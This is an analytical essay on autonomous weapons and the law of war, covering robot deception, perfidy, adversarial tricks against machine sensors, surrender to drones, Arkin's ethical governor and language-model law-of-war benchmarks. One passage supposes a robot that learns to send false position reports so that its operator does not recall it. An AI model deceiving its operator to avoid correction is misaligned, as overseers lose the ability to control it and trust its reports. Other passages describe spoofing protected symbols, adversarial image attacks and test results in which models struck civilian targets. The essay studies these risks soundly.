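A robot like Wagner and Arkin's has payoffs and probabilities but no intention to betray anyone. That doesn't mean an army can avoid the ban on perfidy by using robots. Articles of War's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), by Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei, describes a hypothetical convoy of unmanned vehicles that transmit humanitarian codes and move like a medical evacuation. The defenders' software classifies the convoy as medical and holds fire. The vehicles then release loitering munitions, which kill people. White and his co-authors attribute the intent to whoever designed or operated the convoy for this purpose. That seems clearly right, because a person who hides a bomb in an ambulance is responsible for the deception even though the bomb has no intentions.

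Whether software can be the victim of perfidy is more contested. Article 37 refers to leading an adversary "to believe" something. Velenczei (2025), in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, argues that perfidy requires a victim who can believe and trust, so tricks that exploit an AI system's limits might fall outside the ban. Price (2020), writing about cyberspace, argues that perfidy requires human confidence, and that it should.

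The 2026 article, which Velenczei co-wrote, proposes a broader test based on whether a false signal of protection caused the other side to hold fire, regardless of whether a person or a machine received it. Otherwise the law would create what the article calls a compliance paradox, in which the more reliably an army's software spared ambulances, the more an enemy could gain from faking them. Armies would then have a reason to make their software ignore signs of protection.

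The broader reading serves the purpose of the rule better, although it strains the word "believe". The choice between the two readings matters only when nobody on the defending side looks at the classification. If an officer sees it and accepts it, the attackers have deceived a human being, and even the strict reading applies.

Deception that nobody planned is an even harder case. Articles of War's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?*, by Kwik and Adriaan Wiese, concerns software agents that defend military networks and adapt to their attackers. Such an agent might learn that attackers back off when it imitates a humanitarian organisation. Asser Institute's *Can AI independently decide to commit wartime treachery?* (2025) summarises the worry as agents spoofing symbols such as the red cross without adequate human oversight. A defensive trick of this kind would rarely be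 perfidy, because it usually injures nobody, but the rules on misuse of protected symbols might still apply.

If an armed robot discovered a similar trick and killed someone with it, this might not strictly be perfidy, because no human intended the betrayal. White and his co-authors leave open whether recklessness should be enough for perfidy. Their account suggests an answer for later cases, since operators who have seen the robot do this and send it out again unchanged could hardly say they didn't foresee the second betrayal.

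Wagner and Arkin's design offers some protection, because the robot chooses from a finite set of false signals. If engineers write the set themselves, they can leave out red crosses, white flags and humanitarian codes. Wagner and Arkin also suggest that a robot might learn its signals, which would remove much of this protection. Even a fixed set might not be enough, because the enemy's software could mistake an innocent-looking pattern of movement for an evacuation.

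### Should anyone build deceptive robots?

Georgia Tech's work on robot deception made *Time* magazine's list of the 50 best inventions of 2010, but one critic called it "a stunning display of hubris". Arkin reports both reactions in *Ethics of Robotic Deception* (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2018). He assumes that people widely accept deception in war, but does not try to settle whether robot deception is justified.

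The case for that view is strong. If an army may shoot the soldiers searching for its robot, it may presumably also trick them into searching an empty corridor. Soldiers also expect decoys and camouflage, so they have little reason to call it betrayal when one works. A ruse can save lives on both sides by avoiding a fight, but it can also lead people into an ambush. Whether it is right or wrong therefore depends mostly on the operation it serves.

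Arkin contrasts this with Kant's view that lying is always wrong. But a false trail may not be a lie. In his lectures on ethics, Kant discussed a man who packs his bags so that others will think he is leaving, and said the man had not lied because he had declared nothing. Kant did condemn acts in war that would make trust impossible in a later peace. On that view, the distinction between permitted ruses and prohibited perfidy is roughly right, and a robot's false trail is a permitted ruse.

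Robots make it easier to deceive on a large scale. To fake surrenders or ambulances with people, an army has to find people willing to do it. Articles of War notes that once a deceptive program works, an army can copy it to a whole fleet. If an army uses robots to deceive, people may also stop believing the robots when they are truthful. When a robot tells villagers that a road is safe, or promises enemy soldiers that they can come out unharmed, their lives may depend on believing it. This is a good reason never to use warnings or offers of safety as ruses, even if a particular false message would be lawful.

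Arkin's main worry is that the techniques will spread beyond the military. He asks how anyone could ensure that a deceptive robot is used only in the setting it was designed for, and wrote in 2018 that researchers had "absolutely no guidelines" on this. He and his colleagues had already urged professional societies to discuss, before problems appeared, what rules, if any, should constrain the designers of such robots. Refusing to publish would probably have achieved little, since the basic idea is simple and con artists have long known it. Rules on use look more promising. The law of ruses covers armed conflict, so it does not permit deception by a guard robot in a shopping centre, which deals mostly with ordinary members of the public.

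Arkin's group does see a place for deception in civilian life. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner suggest that a robot may need to deceive in order to act morally, for example when a rescue victim is panicking or a patient with Alzheimer's disease refuses treatment. The motive is kind, but the robot would be deceiving someone it is there to help, and the patient might reasonably object to a machine deciding when to tell him the truth.

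These examples also show that Wagner and Arkin's two conditions don't require the parties to be on opposite sides. Wagner and Arkin say teammates rarely deceive each other because deception works against their shared goals, but that reason no longer applies when their goals differ. Suppose engineers have built a robot to score points for completing its mission, and its operator wants to call the mission off because civilians have appeared. The robot's result depends almost entirely on the operator, who can recall it or switch it off, and their aims conflict. By Wagner and Arkin's test, the situation would warrant deception. A false report of the robot's position would serve the same purpose as the muddy tracks.

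This is an inference from the test, and none of the Georgia Tech experiments involved a robot deceiving its operator. To deceive its operator, a robot would need a model of the operator and false signals to send. Engineers who write the model and the signals by hand can leave both out. They have much less control over a system that learns what its operator wants and which reports lead the operator to keep it running. As with AI systems that mislead their testers, such a system's reports would be poor evidence that it had not learned to deceive.

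## How can an autonomous weapon be deceived, and can a person surrender to one?

An enemy can deceive an autonomous weapon by interfering with what its sensors detect, or by exploiting errors in how its software interprets the data. The weapon has no beliefs that could be false, but if it bombs a dummy tank, the enemy benefits just as he would from deceiving a human crew. An enemy who wants to surrender, however, needs the weapon to interpret his signal correctly and may die if it doesn't.

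### Ways to deceive a machine

Camouflage and decoys are the oldest methods, and they work against people too. During the Vietnam War, American aircraft dropped sensors along jungle trails to detect trucks and soldiers. Communist troops left bags of urine beside the scent sensors and played recordings of engines beside the microphones. The Americans then bombed empty jungle. In 2022, Ukrainian officials said that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. The Russians had found the copies with drones, so they probably deceived the people watching the video. A weapon that chose its own targets from the same pictures could have made the same mistake.

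Other tricks work only on machines. A false satellite signal can make a drone miscalculate its position and attack outside the area its commander set.

Someone who knows which features an image classifier relies on can also deceive it by altering them. In 2018, researchers made a toy turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle. In another experiment, stickers on a stop sign led a classifier to label it a speed limit sign. To people, the objects still looked like a turtle and a stop sign. The researchers had detailed access to the software they attacked. An enemy usually wouldn't have that access until he captured a working drone, but armies that use thousands of drones lose many of them over enemy territory.

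People can sometimes deceive an autonomous system without any technical knowledge. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, of a system for detecting people. A squad of US Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to touch the robot without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. The system had learned to detect people walking, and none of the eight looked like a person walking. A human sentry would probably have done better, because the two Marines in the box could be heard giggling.

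The defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts the story in a book, attributing it to a DARPA official. Scharre warned that the test did not show what systems could do by 2023. A detector trained on more varied pictures would probably notice a moving box. Scharre's more lasting point is that an enemy will keep looking for whatever the training left out.

Simpler weapons have different weaknesses. In the 2024 talk *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, Scharre describes a Ukrainian drone whose pilot picked a target and took his hands off the controls. The software then kept the drone centred on a patch of pixels until it hit. Tricks aimed at a classifier would not affect this drone, because it did not classify anything, but a decoy could still deceive the pilot.

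### Why a machine is different from a soldier

If a disguise has an even chance of deceiving any one soldier, and ten soldiers judge independently, it will deceive all ten only about once in a thousand times. Ten drones with the same software and similar views will tend to make the same mistake. The real difference is smaller, because soldiers copy one another's mistakes and drones rarely have identical views. Still, an enemy can test a trick on one captured drone and expect it to work on the others, which he can't do with a captured soldier.

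This uniformity helps the drones' owners once they discover the trick, because engineers can correct every copy. Machines also resist some tricks that work on people. A painted net may hide a tank from a soldier's eyes but not the tank's engine heat from a thermal camera.

But somebody has to notice the trick first. In 1983, Soviet satellites detected sunlight glinting on clouds, and a warning computer classified it as American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles than the computer showed. The error was accidental, but a deliberate trick could cause the same kind of error. An autonomous weapon acting on that warning would have attacked before anyone could question it.

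People in Petrov's position are sometimes wrong, as the crew of the *Vincennes* were when they rejected a correct identification. A person's main advantage is knowing things that sensors do not record, such as how an enemy would probably start a war.

Deception can also make a weapon more dangerous to bystanders. If an army disguised its tanks to give off heat like buses, the enemy might respond by setting its weapons to attack anything that gave off heat like a bus.

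### Who breaks the law when a trick kills civilians?

The worst outcome would be for someone to trick an autonomous weapon into attacking civilians. A person who does this on purpose is using the enemy's weapon to kill them and deserves most of the blame. The law is less clear when the victims are the deceiver's own people, because Additional Protocol I defines an attack as violence "against the adversary". A prosecutor might then have to rely on other rules, such as the ban on using civilians as shields or ordinary laws against murder.

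More often, the deceiver would only be trying to save himself. Placing a dummy tank in an empty field is a lawful ruse, but placing it in a residential street could lead the enemy to bomb the street, and each side must take feasible precautions to protect the civilians under its control. Disguising a real tank as a bus endangers bus passengers, and if the crew use the disguise to get close and kill, they commit perfidy.

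Under the Protocol, an enemy's violations do not release the side that launched the weapon from its duties to civilians. *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note from Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, lists among these duties taking "constant care" to spare civilians and doing everything feasible to verify that a target is not protected. A commander who did all this and was still deceived may not have broken any rule.

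If the weapon was out of contact, however, nobody could verify anything when it attacked. The army could say that checking wasn't feasible, but this is a poor excuse because the army chose the weapon, and the law also requires precautions in that choice. The excuse is even weaker once commanders know about the trick. Both the army and the side that deceived it can be at fault for the same deaths.

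Deception may be difficult to prove. If it relied on an altered pattern that people can't see, investigators' pictures might show only an ordinary bus. An army could also blame an enemy trick for a mistake its software made without one. To test that claim, investigators would need the weapon's original sensor recordings and a copy of its software.

### The duty to accept surrender

A soldier who surrenders gives up his cover and his weapon and depends on the enemy not to shoot him. Additional Protocol I protects anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", provided that he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. It protects people whom the attacker recognised, or should have recognised, as *hors de combat*, so an army can't defend an attack simply by saying that its weapon failed to detect a white flag. The Protocol also forbids fighting on the basis that there will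 be no survivors.

A practical reason for these rules, according to *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (Sparrow, 2015), is that surrender saves the lives of those who give up and of the soldiers who would otherwise have to keep fighting them. Sparrow argues that machines may be unable to recognise surrender reliably for decades, even if they become very good at telling military targets from civilian ones.

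Recognising a surrender is difficult partly because a weapon has to detect what soldiers are doing, for example that they have dropped their rifles and come out with their hands up. The signals also vary. Tank crews who surrender typically turn the turret backwards, open the hatches and stand on or beside the tank. The reversed turrets at Khafji were not enough on their own to show surrender. A submarine may surface and fly a white flag.

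Sparrow thinks that recognising surrender means recognising intentions, because the signals vary so much. The soldier must intend to stop fighting and put himself in the enemy's hands, and must intend to signal this. Sparrow adds that the soldier must also intend the signal to be so clear that missing it would be unreasonable. A man who throws up his arms to protect his face from a blast may look as if he is surrendering, but he has none of these intentions.

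The argument about perception is more dated than the argument about intentions, because software has become much better since 2015 at following people's limbs in video. A weapon could probably learn to recognise raised hands in good light. It would have more trouble with a wounded man who can't raise his arms, or with a handwritten message like the one on cardboard that two Russian soldiers reportedly used to surrender in 2025.

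### Real and feigned surrender

If a weapon spared everyone who signalled surrender, enemy soldiers could put their hands up whenever it arrived and pick up their rifles once it had gone. Sparrow therefore thinks the weapon must also distinguish real surrenders from fake ones, which is harder than recognising the signal.

It might be better for the weapon not to try to tell real surrenders from fake ones. Suppose soldiers signal surrender 1,000 times and 20 of the signals are fake. A weapon that classified 90% of each kind correctly would attack 18 fakers and 98 people who had really surrendered. Unless fakes were very common or the weapon was extremely accurate, it would be safer to program it to spare everyone who signals surrender until they do something hostile.

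A soldier can't always be so generous, because a man with his hands up may have a grenade, but a robot can take that risk. In the worst case, a prisoner who attacks a robot just destroys some metal, said Oleg Fedorishin of the Ukrainian robot maker DevDroid, according to Antena 3's *„Niciun risc pentru trupele noastre”. Rușii se predau pe capete*, which draws on a Business Insider interview. This answers a good part of Sparrow's worry, and it's one of the better arguments for sending a machine to accept a surrender. But a person who fakes surrender and is spared by the robot may kill someone later, and people still have to collect the prisoners at some point.

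Most autonomous weapons can't take anyone into custody. Sparrow points out that soldiers might surrender to one and, if nobody came for them within a reasonable time, be within their rights to rejoin the fight. Armies might then come to regard every surrender to a machine as a trick, which he says would be disastrous.

Some hold that nobody can surrender unless an enemy unit is there to accept. On this view, an autonomous weapon wouldn't need to recognise surrender. Sparrow thinks the view would also rule out sending autonomous weapons to hunt over long periods, because the soldiers they found would have no way to surrender.

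### How good would a weapon have to be?

Human soldiers also shoot enemies who are trying to surrender, by mistake or because they don't bother to check. Supporters of autonomous weapons can reasonably say that a machine that did this less often would save lives. Sparrow considers three standards a weapon might have to meet, without choosing between them: doing as well as soldiers actually do, doing as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort to check, or almost never attacking anyone who has surrendered.

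The middle standard seems the most defensible. A standard based on actual soldiers would make allowance for careless ones, and a person who surrenders is owed at least as much care from a robot as from a human soldier. Near-perfection would be better, but even a long series of tests could not show that a weapon had achieved it.

Sparrow also examines ways around the problem. The weapon could require a person's approval before every attack, but then it would not be autonomous, and it would be useless when the enemy jammed its link to that person. Alternatively, it could attack only people who were firing. Sparrow counts it as a limitation that enemy soldiers would soon learn to stop firing when the weapon appeared. He grants, though, that a weapon that stopped the enemy from firing just by circling overhead would be quite useful.

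Soldiers could also carry radio beacons to signal surrender. Insurgents would probably not have them, and a soldier who lost his beacon could not surrender unless the weapon also recognised the usual signs.

Sparrow prefers to use such weapons only where surrender is rare or easy to recognise. In air-to-air combat there is no widely agreed way to surrender, and ships signal surrender with flags and lights that machines can detect fairly well. This restriction is sensible, but it rules out most fighting on land, where armies most want to replace soldiers.

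The time between launch and attack also matters. A torpedo can run for up to 40 minutes, and if its target surrenders in that time, Sparrow calls the result a tragedy but not a war crime. He says such a weapon is on a tight leash, because the person who fired it could first check that the target had not surrendered. An unmanned submarine that hunts every warship in a large area for months is on a long leash. Nobody has checked whether any particular ship has surrendered, and the more ships the submarine may attack, the more likely it is to meet one that has. Sparrow says he remains "conflicted" about whether a low enough risk would make using such a weapon acceptable.

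The risk to people who surrender depends on how long the weapon searches for targets and whether someone who could call it off is watching, as well as on its software. Defenders of these weapons can point out that shells and anti-tank mines don't recognise surrender either, and that attackers need not offer the enemy a chance to surrender before they strike. That is a good defence of a surprise attack lasting a few seconds, but a less convincing one for a drone that spends hours searching for people to attack. An artillery observer who sees a white flag can tell the guns to stop, while nobody can stop a drone that is out of contact.

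### Surrenders to drones so far

The first well-known surrender to a drone took place in February 1991, during the Gulf War. The battleship USS *Missouri* had shelled Iraqi positions on Faylaka Island, off Kuwait, using a small unarmed Pioneer drone to direct its guns. The USS *Wisconsin* then flew its own Pioneer low over the island. According to We Are The Mighty's *This was the first time in history that humans surrendered*, the Iraqis recognised the sound of its engine, expected another bombardment, and waved handkerchiefs and bedsheets. The drone's operator reportedly asked his captain what to do with them.

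Accounts disagree about the details. HistoryCentral's *United States Naval Aviation*, a chronology, puts the number of soldiers at forty and adds that they thought the aircraft was manned. A Navy document released by the US Department of Defense (1996) says "hundreds". The US Navy maintains that the surrender "did actually happen", while *Drone of the Day* calls the popular version "completely debunked" in *Unmanned*, a book by the same author. Even if the story is true, it is weak evidence that people will trust machines, because the drone had no weapon and the Iraqis were surrendering to a battleship whose crew could see them. Helicopters with loudspeakers went to the island to round up prisoners four days later.

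Surrendering to drones became much more common in Ukraine. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* describes the Ukrainian programme "I Want to Live", which lets a Russian soldier arrange his surrender by text message, wait for a drone and follow it out with his hands up. He has to trust the drone's pilot and the army that made the offer, but he doesn't have to rely on software to recognise his surrender.

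In the summer of 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade claimed to have captured a position in the Kharkiv region using only drones and ground robots. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First* reports that as a robot approached, Russian soldiers wrote on cardboard that they wanted to surrender. Ukrainian soldiers saw the message through a drone, and aerial drones guided two survivors to Ukrainian lines. The Kyiv Independent (2025) also relied on the brigade's statement, which gave no exact date. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), apparently describing the same operation, puts the number of prisoners at seventeen and adds that the robot broadcast the message "Surrender or die". The reports agree that people were watching, but few of their other details match.

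A video from January 2026 shows three Russians surrendering to a robot armed with a machine gun. Euromaidan Press' *For first time in history, Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian* calls the robot "autonomous" but also says it works under remote supervision. Its software can find and track targets. Tangermann's *Russian Soldiers Seen Surrendering to Gun-Wielding Robot* describes such robots as remotely operated and notes that a second drone seemed to be watching the men. Fedorishin, whose company built the robot, suspected that Ukrainian soldiers were nearby too.

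Sometimes soldiers don't know they are surrendering to a robot. *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports a case in which Russians heard a machine gun and gave up, and the Ukrainian soldiers behind the robot took them prisoner.

The largest claimed surrender to robots dates from the autumn of 2026. In *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*, Kottasová and Vlasova (2026) report Ukraine's claim that it dropped robots with heavy guns more than 10 kilometres behind Russian lines, controlled them from command centres and forced 250 soldiers to surrender. CNN could not verify the claim or the video, which shows Ukrainian soldiers guarding the prisoners. Some prisoners said they had been eating bark and grass, so hunger may have contributed as much to the surrender as the robots did.

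These cases show that people will surrender to a machine when they have few alternatives, and that a remote operator can recognise an improvised signal. There is no evidence in any of them that software decided by itself to accept a surrender, and they provide almost no evidence about weapons that choose their own targets.

Surrenders to piloted drones may make autonomous ones more dangerous to people who want to give up. Russian soldiers have learned that someone may be watching through a drone's camera and may spare them. If Ukraine sent out autonomous drones of the same model, a soldier could not tell which kind was approaching, and might leave cover with his hands up when nobody was watching through the camera. An army that invites its enemies to surrender to drones should keep autonomous ones away from places where it expects enemy soldiers to do so.

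## Can a machine be built to obey the laws of war?

Engineers can build a machine that obeys some of the laws of war, mainly those that forbid attacks on particular kinds of people and places. A program can apply such a rule every time if it receives correct information about what is in front of it. Rules that call for judgement, above all proportionality, are much harder to program.

The most fully specified attempt is the ethical governor, a prototype that Arkin's laboratory at Georgia Tech built around 2009 with funding from the US Army's research office and ran in a simulator. Arkin wanted to test his claim that robots could eventually fight more humanely than soldiers do. He named the prototype after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which keeps the engine within safe limits.

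### How the governor handles a proposed attack

Arkin and colleagues place the governor between the software that controls the robot's behaviour and the hardware that fires its weapons. The control software can propose an attack, but no weapon fires unless the governor permits it. Before the governor evaluates any attack, the robot must have authority to use lethal force, there must be a military need for it, and someone must have accepted responsibility.

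The governor first turns data from sensors, maps and mission orders into statements that are either true or false, such as that the target is inside the permitted area or near a medical facility. One of these statements is that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. If it hasn't, it is not allowed to attack, but it can try to become more certain, for example by moving closer.

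The robot then checks the attack against a list of prohibitions, which engineers write as short logical formulas based on the laws of war and the rules of engagement (a force's own orders about when it may fire). A single match blocks the attack. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot asks friendly forces to take him prisoner.

Even when an attack breaks no prohibition, the robot may fire only if at least one obligation in the rules of engagement requires it to. Otherwise it holds fire and carries on with its mission. This is stricter than the rule for most soldiers, who are often allowed to shoot when they are not obliged to.

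In the last step, proportionality, the program searches the available weapons, firing patterns and release positions for the combination most likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. Arkin and colleagues base this on the philosopher Michael Walzer's argument that attackers must actively try to reduce civilian deaths, not merely avoid intending them. If no option is proportionate, the robot doesn't fire.

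### The funeral

In one simulated test, loosely modelled on a real event, a drone patrols with orders to attack enemy soldiers and vehicles inside marked kill zones. In one zone it finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral. The control software proposes an attack, as it does whenever it identifies an enemy. But one prohibition forbids attacking any identified target near a cultural landmark, and the researchers count the cemetery as one. The governor therefore blocks the strike without going on to the obligations or the proportionality search, and reports the reason to the commander.

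This is the right result for a rather narrow reason. The prohibition has only two terms, one for an identified target and one for a nearby landmark, and neither concerns mourners. The rule would not have protected the same people if they had carried the coffin a mile down the road, or if the cemetery had been missing from the drone's map.

The rule also forbids too much. The law protects cultural property, but the formula protects any enemy who stands near it, so the robot would not fire on a gun crew shooting from beside a museum. An enemy who worked this out could shield his tanks by parking them beside museums.

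Engineers can add exceptions, but they have to think of them first. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), which concerns robots in general, a language model does some of this work. It generates a situation that tests a rule, then uses that situation to amend the rule and make it more general. The method could find gaps that tired engineers would miss, though it is less likely to find those that the model itself overlooks.

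### A score called guilt

The governor acts before a strike. Afterwards, another program, the ethical adaptor, compares the actual harm with the harm the robot predicted. If the harm was worse by more than a set margin, the adaptor adds points to a running total called "guilt". Criticism from operators can also raise the total. "Fault score" might have been a better name, since Arkin and colleagues stress that the robot feels nothing.

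The total never falls during a mission. As it rises, the adaptor disables the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive. When the total reaches a set maximum, the adaptor disables any that remain. The robot can then do only jobs such as reconnaissance until people have reviewed what happened. An operator can override this, but must explicitly accept responsibility and submit to an outside review.

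The formula adapts a psychological model of how likely a person is to feel guilty. It multiplies each kind of harm by a weight, adds the results together and multiplies the sum by a factor for military necessity. (The full version also includes a threshold for each robot and an adjustment by the operator, which the published example leaves out.)

In that example, an unmanned helicopter drops a guided bomb after predicting no harm to civilians. Ground troops then find two dead civilians, and the robot detects serious damage to a building. Each death counts for 1. Underestimating the casualties adds 50, and underestimating the damage to buildings adds 25. The mission is of medium necessity, so the factor is 0.75:

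0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

The maximum is 100. The adaptor disables the bombs, and the helicopter continues with missiles and a gun. A missile strike then kills more civilians than predicted, the score reaches the maximum, and the adaptor disables everything. Two strikes like the first would have had the same effect, with a total of 115.5. The result depends on how important the mission is:

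| Military necessity | Factor | Score for one such strike | Strikes needed to disarm the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 77 | 2 |
| Medium | 0.75 | 57.75 | 2 |
| High | 0.5 | 38.5 | 3 |

So the same two deaths count for half as much on a mission of high necessity as on one of low necessity. This presumably comes from the law, which allows more civilian harm when the expected military advantage is greater. But the two largest terms in the formula already measure harm beyond what the target's importance allowed, so reducing them because the mission is important counts importance twice.

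The discount also fits badly with the adaptor's purpose. If a robot predicts no civilian harm and then kills two people, something is probably wrong with its predictions, and a more important mission doesn't make them more accurate. A commander might still want to use an unreliable robot in an emergency, but the override already allows that. The override also requires someone to take responsibility, whereas the factor gives the robot extra leeway automatically.

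The score also measures surprise more than harm. A strike that killed twenty civilians, as the robot had predicted, would add nothing to the score unless somebody complained. But a single casualty on the robot's own side has infinite weight and disarms the robot at once.

The adaptor also depends on someone finding the bodies. Without the ground troops in the example, the robot would have recorded only the damaged building, for a score of 18.75, and disarming the robot would have taken six such strikes.

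Arkin and colleagues say that they chose the weights arbitrarily and do not recommend them for real missions, and they suggest using simulation or machine learning to set them. Arbitrary weights are reasonable in a proof of concept, but choosing the weights is the hard part. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) proposes a way to derive such weights automatically and applies it to an imaginary autonomous weapon that must balance protecting its own force against proportionality. However, information theory measures how much an observation reduces uncertainty, which is different from how much a death matters.

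### What the design takes for granted

If the robot's sensors identify a wedding party as enemy soldiers, the governor can apply every rule correctly and still permit an attack. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge assuming accurate target recognition, which they say was beyond the technology of the time in most situations. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, reports the roboticist Noel Sharkey's view that sensors could tell that something was human but not much else.

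Arkin replies that machines should eventually recognise targets better than people do, because they process data faster, carry more kinds of sensor and can combine views from many places. This is a good argument about hidden tanks, but extra cameras do little to help a machine tell a fighter from a farmer who owns a rifle.

Proportionality is a problem even if the machine's recognition is perfect. The governor's search finds the least harmful way to destroy a target, and attackers have a legal duty to look for one. But they must also judge whether the least harmful attack would still do too much harm. A program can do this only if someone has already decided how much civilian harm destroying each target would justify. A commander could set such limits before the mission, but the value of destroying a bridge depends on whether the enemy still needs to cross it, which may change within the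 hour.

*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) simulates a person and an AI system jointly judging whether an attack is proportionate. In the imaginary case, planners want to use a cyber attack to shut down air defences in a coastal city, but the attack might also cut hospital data links. For the first 30 minutes, the person and the AI system learn from each other, and the expected military advantage slightly outweighs the harm. Under high uncertainty, the person's trust then collapses, the AI system loses most of its authority, and the calculated military advantage turns negative.

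This result is weak evidence about real teams because it follows from equations and coefficients that the researchers chose. In their model, military advantage depends partly on how much authority the AI system has, which seems to have little to do with what "military advantage" means in law.

Bellaby raises a more basic objection, that a coded machine is not a full ethical agent because it can act only within the limits its makers set. The makers also have to decide which ethics to code. Kant's ethics, utilitarianism and just war theory would lead to different programs, and even the law that grew out of just war theory may not be detailed enough. A machine that could reflect on its instructions and reject them might be a real ethical agent, but Bellaby thinks it would be too unpredictable to use as a weapon.

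He is probably right that "ethical" is the wrong word for the governor, but that doesn't show the governor wouldn't work. A speed limiter prevents speeding without making a lorry law-abiding. Arkin also avoids much of the dispute between moral theories by coding existing laws and orders.

Bellaby's objection has more force when an attack is lawful but a decent soldier would not make it. Once the rules of engagement require the robot to fire and it has passed the other checks, nothing in the governor can make it hold back out of pity. Arkin and colleagues concede that they could not build compassion in directly, but reply that the laws of war already contain a good deal of it, so a robot that obeyed them strictly would show compassion to civilians and the wounded. This seems right about the people the law protects, but it does not help an enemy soldier whom the law allows the robot to kill.

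They also reply that a robot that can stop using its weapons after unexpected harm is better than one that can't. That is true if the army would have sent the robot anyway, but less clear if the army sends it only because its lawyers believe the governor makes the robot safe.

### Measuring obedience

More recent American work has tried to measure ethical behaviour instead of producing it. DARPA (2024) says its ASIMOV programme aims to measure how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to handle it. The programme does not build weapons or write their software. Seven contractors are trying different approaches. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, called the work "wildly aspirational" and said that DARPA did not know whether it was possible.

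The New Republic reports that DARPA's budget request included $5 million for the programme in 2024 and $22 million in 2025. The philosopher Peter Asaro told the magazine that there were plenty of unemployed philosophers, but wondered how many wanted to work for the military. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Wanted* describes a 24-month programme, which would end around December 2026 if it started when DARPA announced the contracts.

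One contractor, Kitware (2024), received $3.9 million to lead a team building a benchmark. Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) seem to describe that benchmark in *REBAR*, since several of them work at Kitware. REBAR breaks down the Pentagon's five principles for AI, which include reliability and traceability, into 135 things that a simulator can record.

In REBAR's published example, a drone passes a test if it detects a vehicle in at least half of the video frames that show it. REBAR rates the test's difficulty from 0 to 100 on each of several factors, such as rain, fog and the drone's altitude, and counts only the lowest rating.

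REBAR's way of combining results is odd because a system can score higher by failing a task. In the paper's worked example, a system faces three tasks with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80. If it passes all three, it scores 30, the difficulty of the easiest. If it fails the easiest and passes the other two, it scores 50, though a separate "confidence" figure falls from 100% to 66%. An official who looked only at the scores would choose a system that failed the easiest task over one that passed all three.

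Much of what REBAR calls ethical difficulty is just poor visibility. Engineers can add other factors, such as the number of bystanders, but the demonstration cannot show whether a weapon would hold fire, because its drone only searches for equipment and reports it.

Cadets at West Point have worked on software that scores the commander instead. DVIDS's *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) describes training in which users decide how to employ autonomous weapons alongside human teams, then receive an ethical score. Focusing on the commander seems sensible, because even Arkin's governor depends on people to set the kill zones and the importance of the mission. The software's designers still have to supply a standard for a good decision.

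### Language models and the law of war

Language models, the software behind chatbots, might seem to avoid the need to write every rule in advance. They have learned from a great deal of text, some of it about the laws of war, and can discuss situations that no engineer has listed.

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 136 situations based on conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and asked for a course of action. Three language models marked the answers using checklists written by three experts in military law.

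| Model | Legal limits mentioned | Lawful decisions | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.4% | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 84.1% | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.3% | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 75.4% | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 70.1% | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.2% | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 28.7% | 35.0% | 1.5% |
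| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.4% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

The models that mentioned more of the relevant legal limits also made more lawful decisions. Li and colleagues conclude that models break the law mainly because they fail to identify that it applies. The governor, by contrast, checks every rule on its list, but it can't apply any others.

The leading scores may be slightly too high because Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 marked the answers, including their own. The experts' checklists should have limited any favouritism, but human markers would have been better.

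Li and colleagues also say that a model's refusals are unrelated to how lawfully it acts. Their figures don't quite support this, because the three models that refused most often also made the most lawful decisions. The pattern of refusals still looks arbitrary. Those three models all refused situations from the Arab-Israeli conflict, while none of the nine models refused any from the former Soviet Union.

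The worst results came from the small models, which matter most for a drone that has lost contact and must carry its software on board. Li and colleagues ran these on a laptop and compressed them to save memory. The heaviest compression cut Llama-3.2-3B's share of lawful decisions from 31.0% to 7.5%. Even then, the three small models took an average of 17 to 20 seconds to decide, far too slow to stop a missile.

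*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested older models by having them run six imaginary countries through a 14-turn crisis. Each country could take up to three actions a turn from a list of 30, which included strikes on a hospital, a refugee camp and a religious gathering. Gemini 2.5 struck at least one purely civilian target in 16.7% of its runs, and Llama 3.1 in 66.7%. A run allowed up to 252 actions, so these strikes were a small share of all choices, even for Llama, which averaged 3.47 a run. The expected civilian deaths per strike on civilian or dual-use targets rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

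Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) found that more recent models often marked civilians and surrendering soldiers as targets in drone images, although the test did not measure legal compliance.

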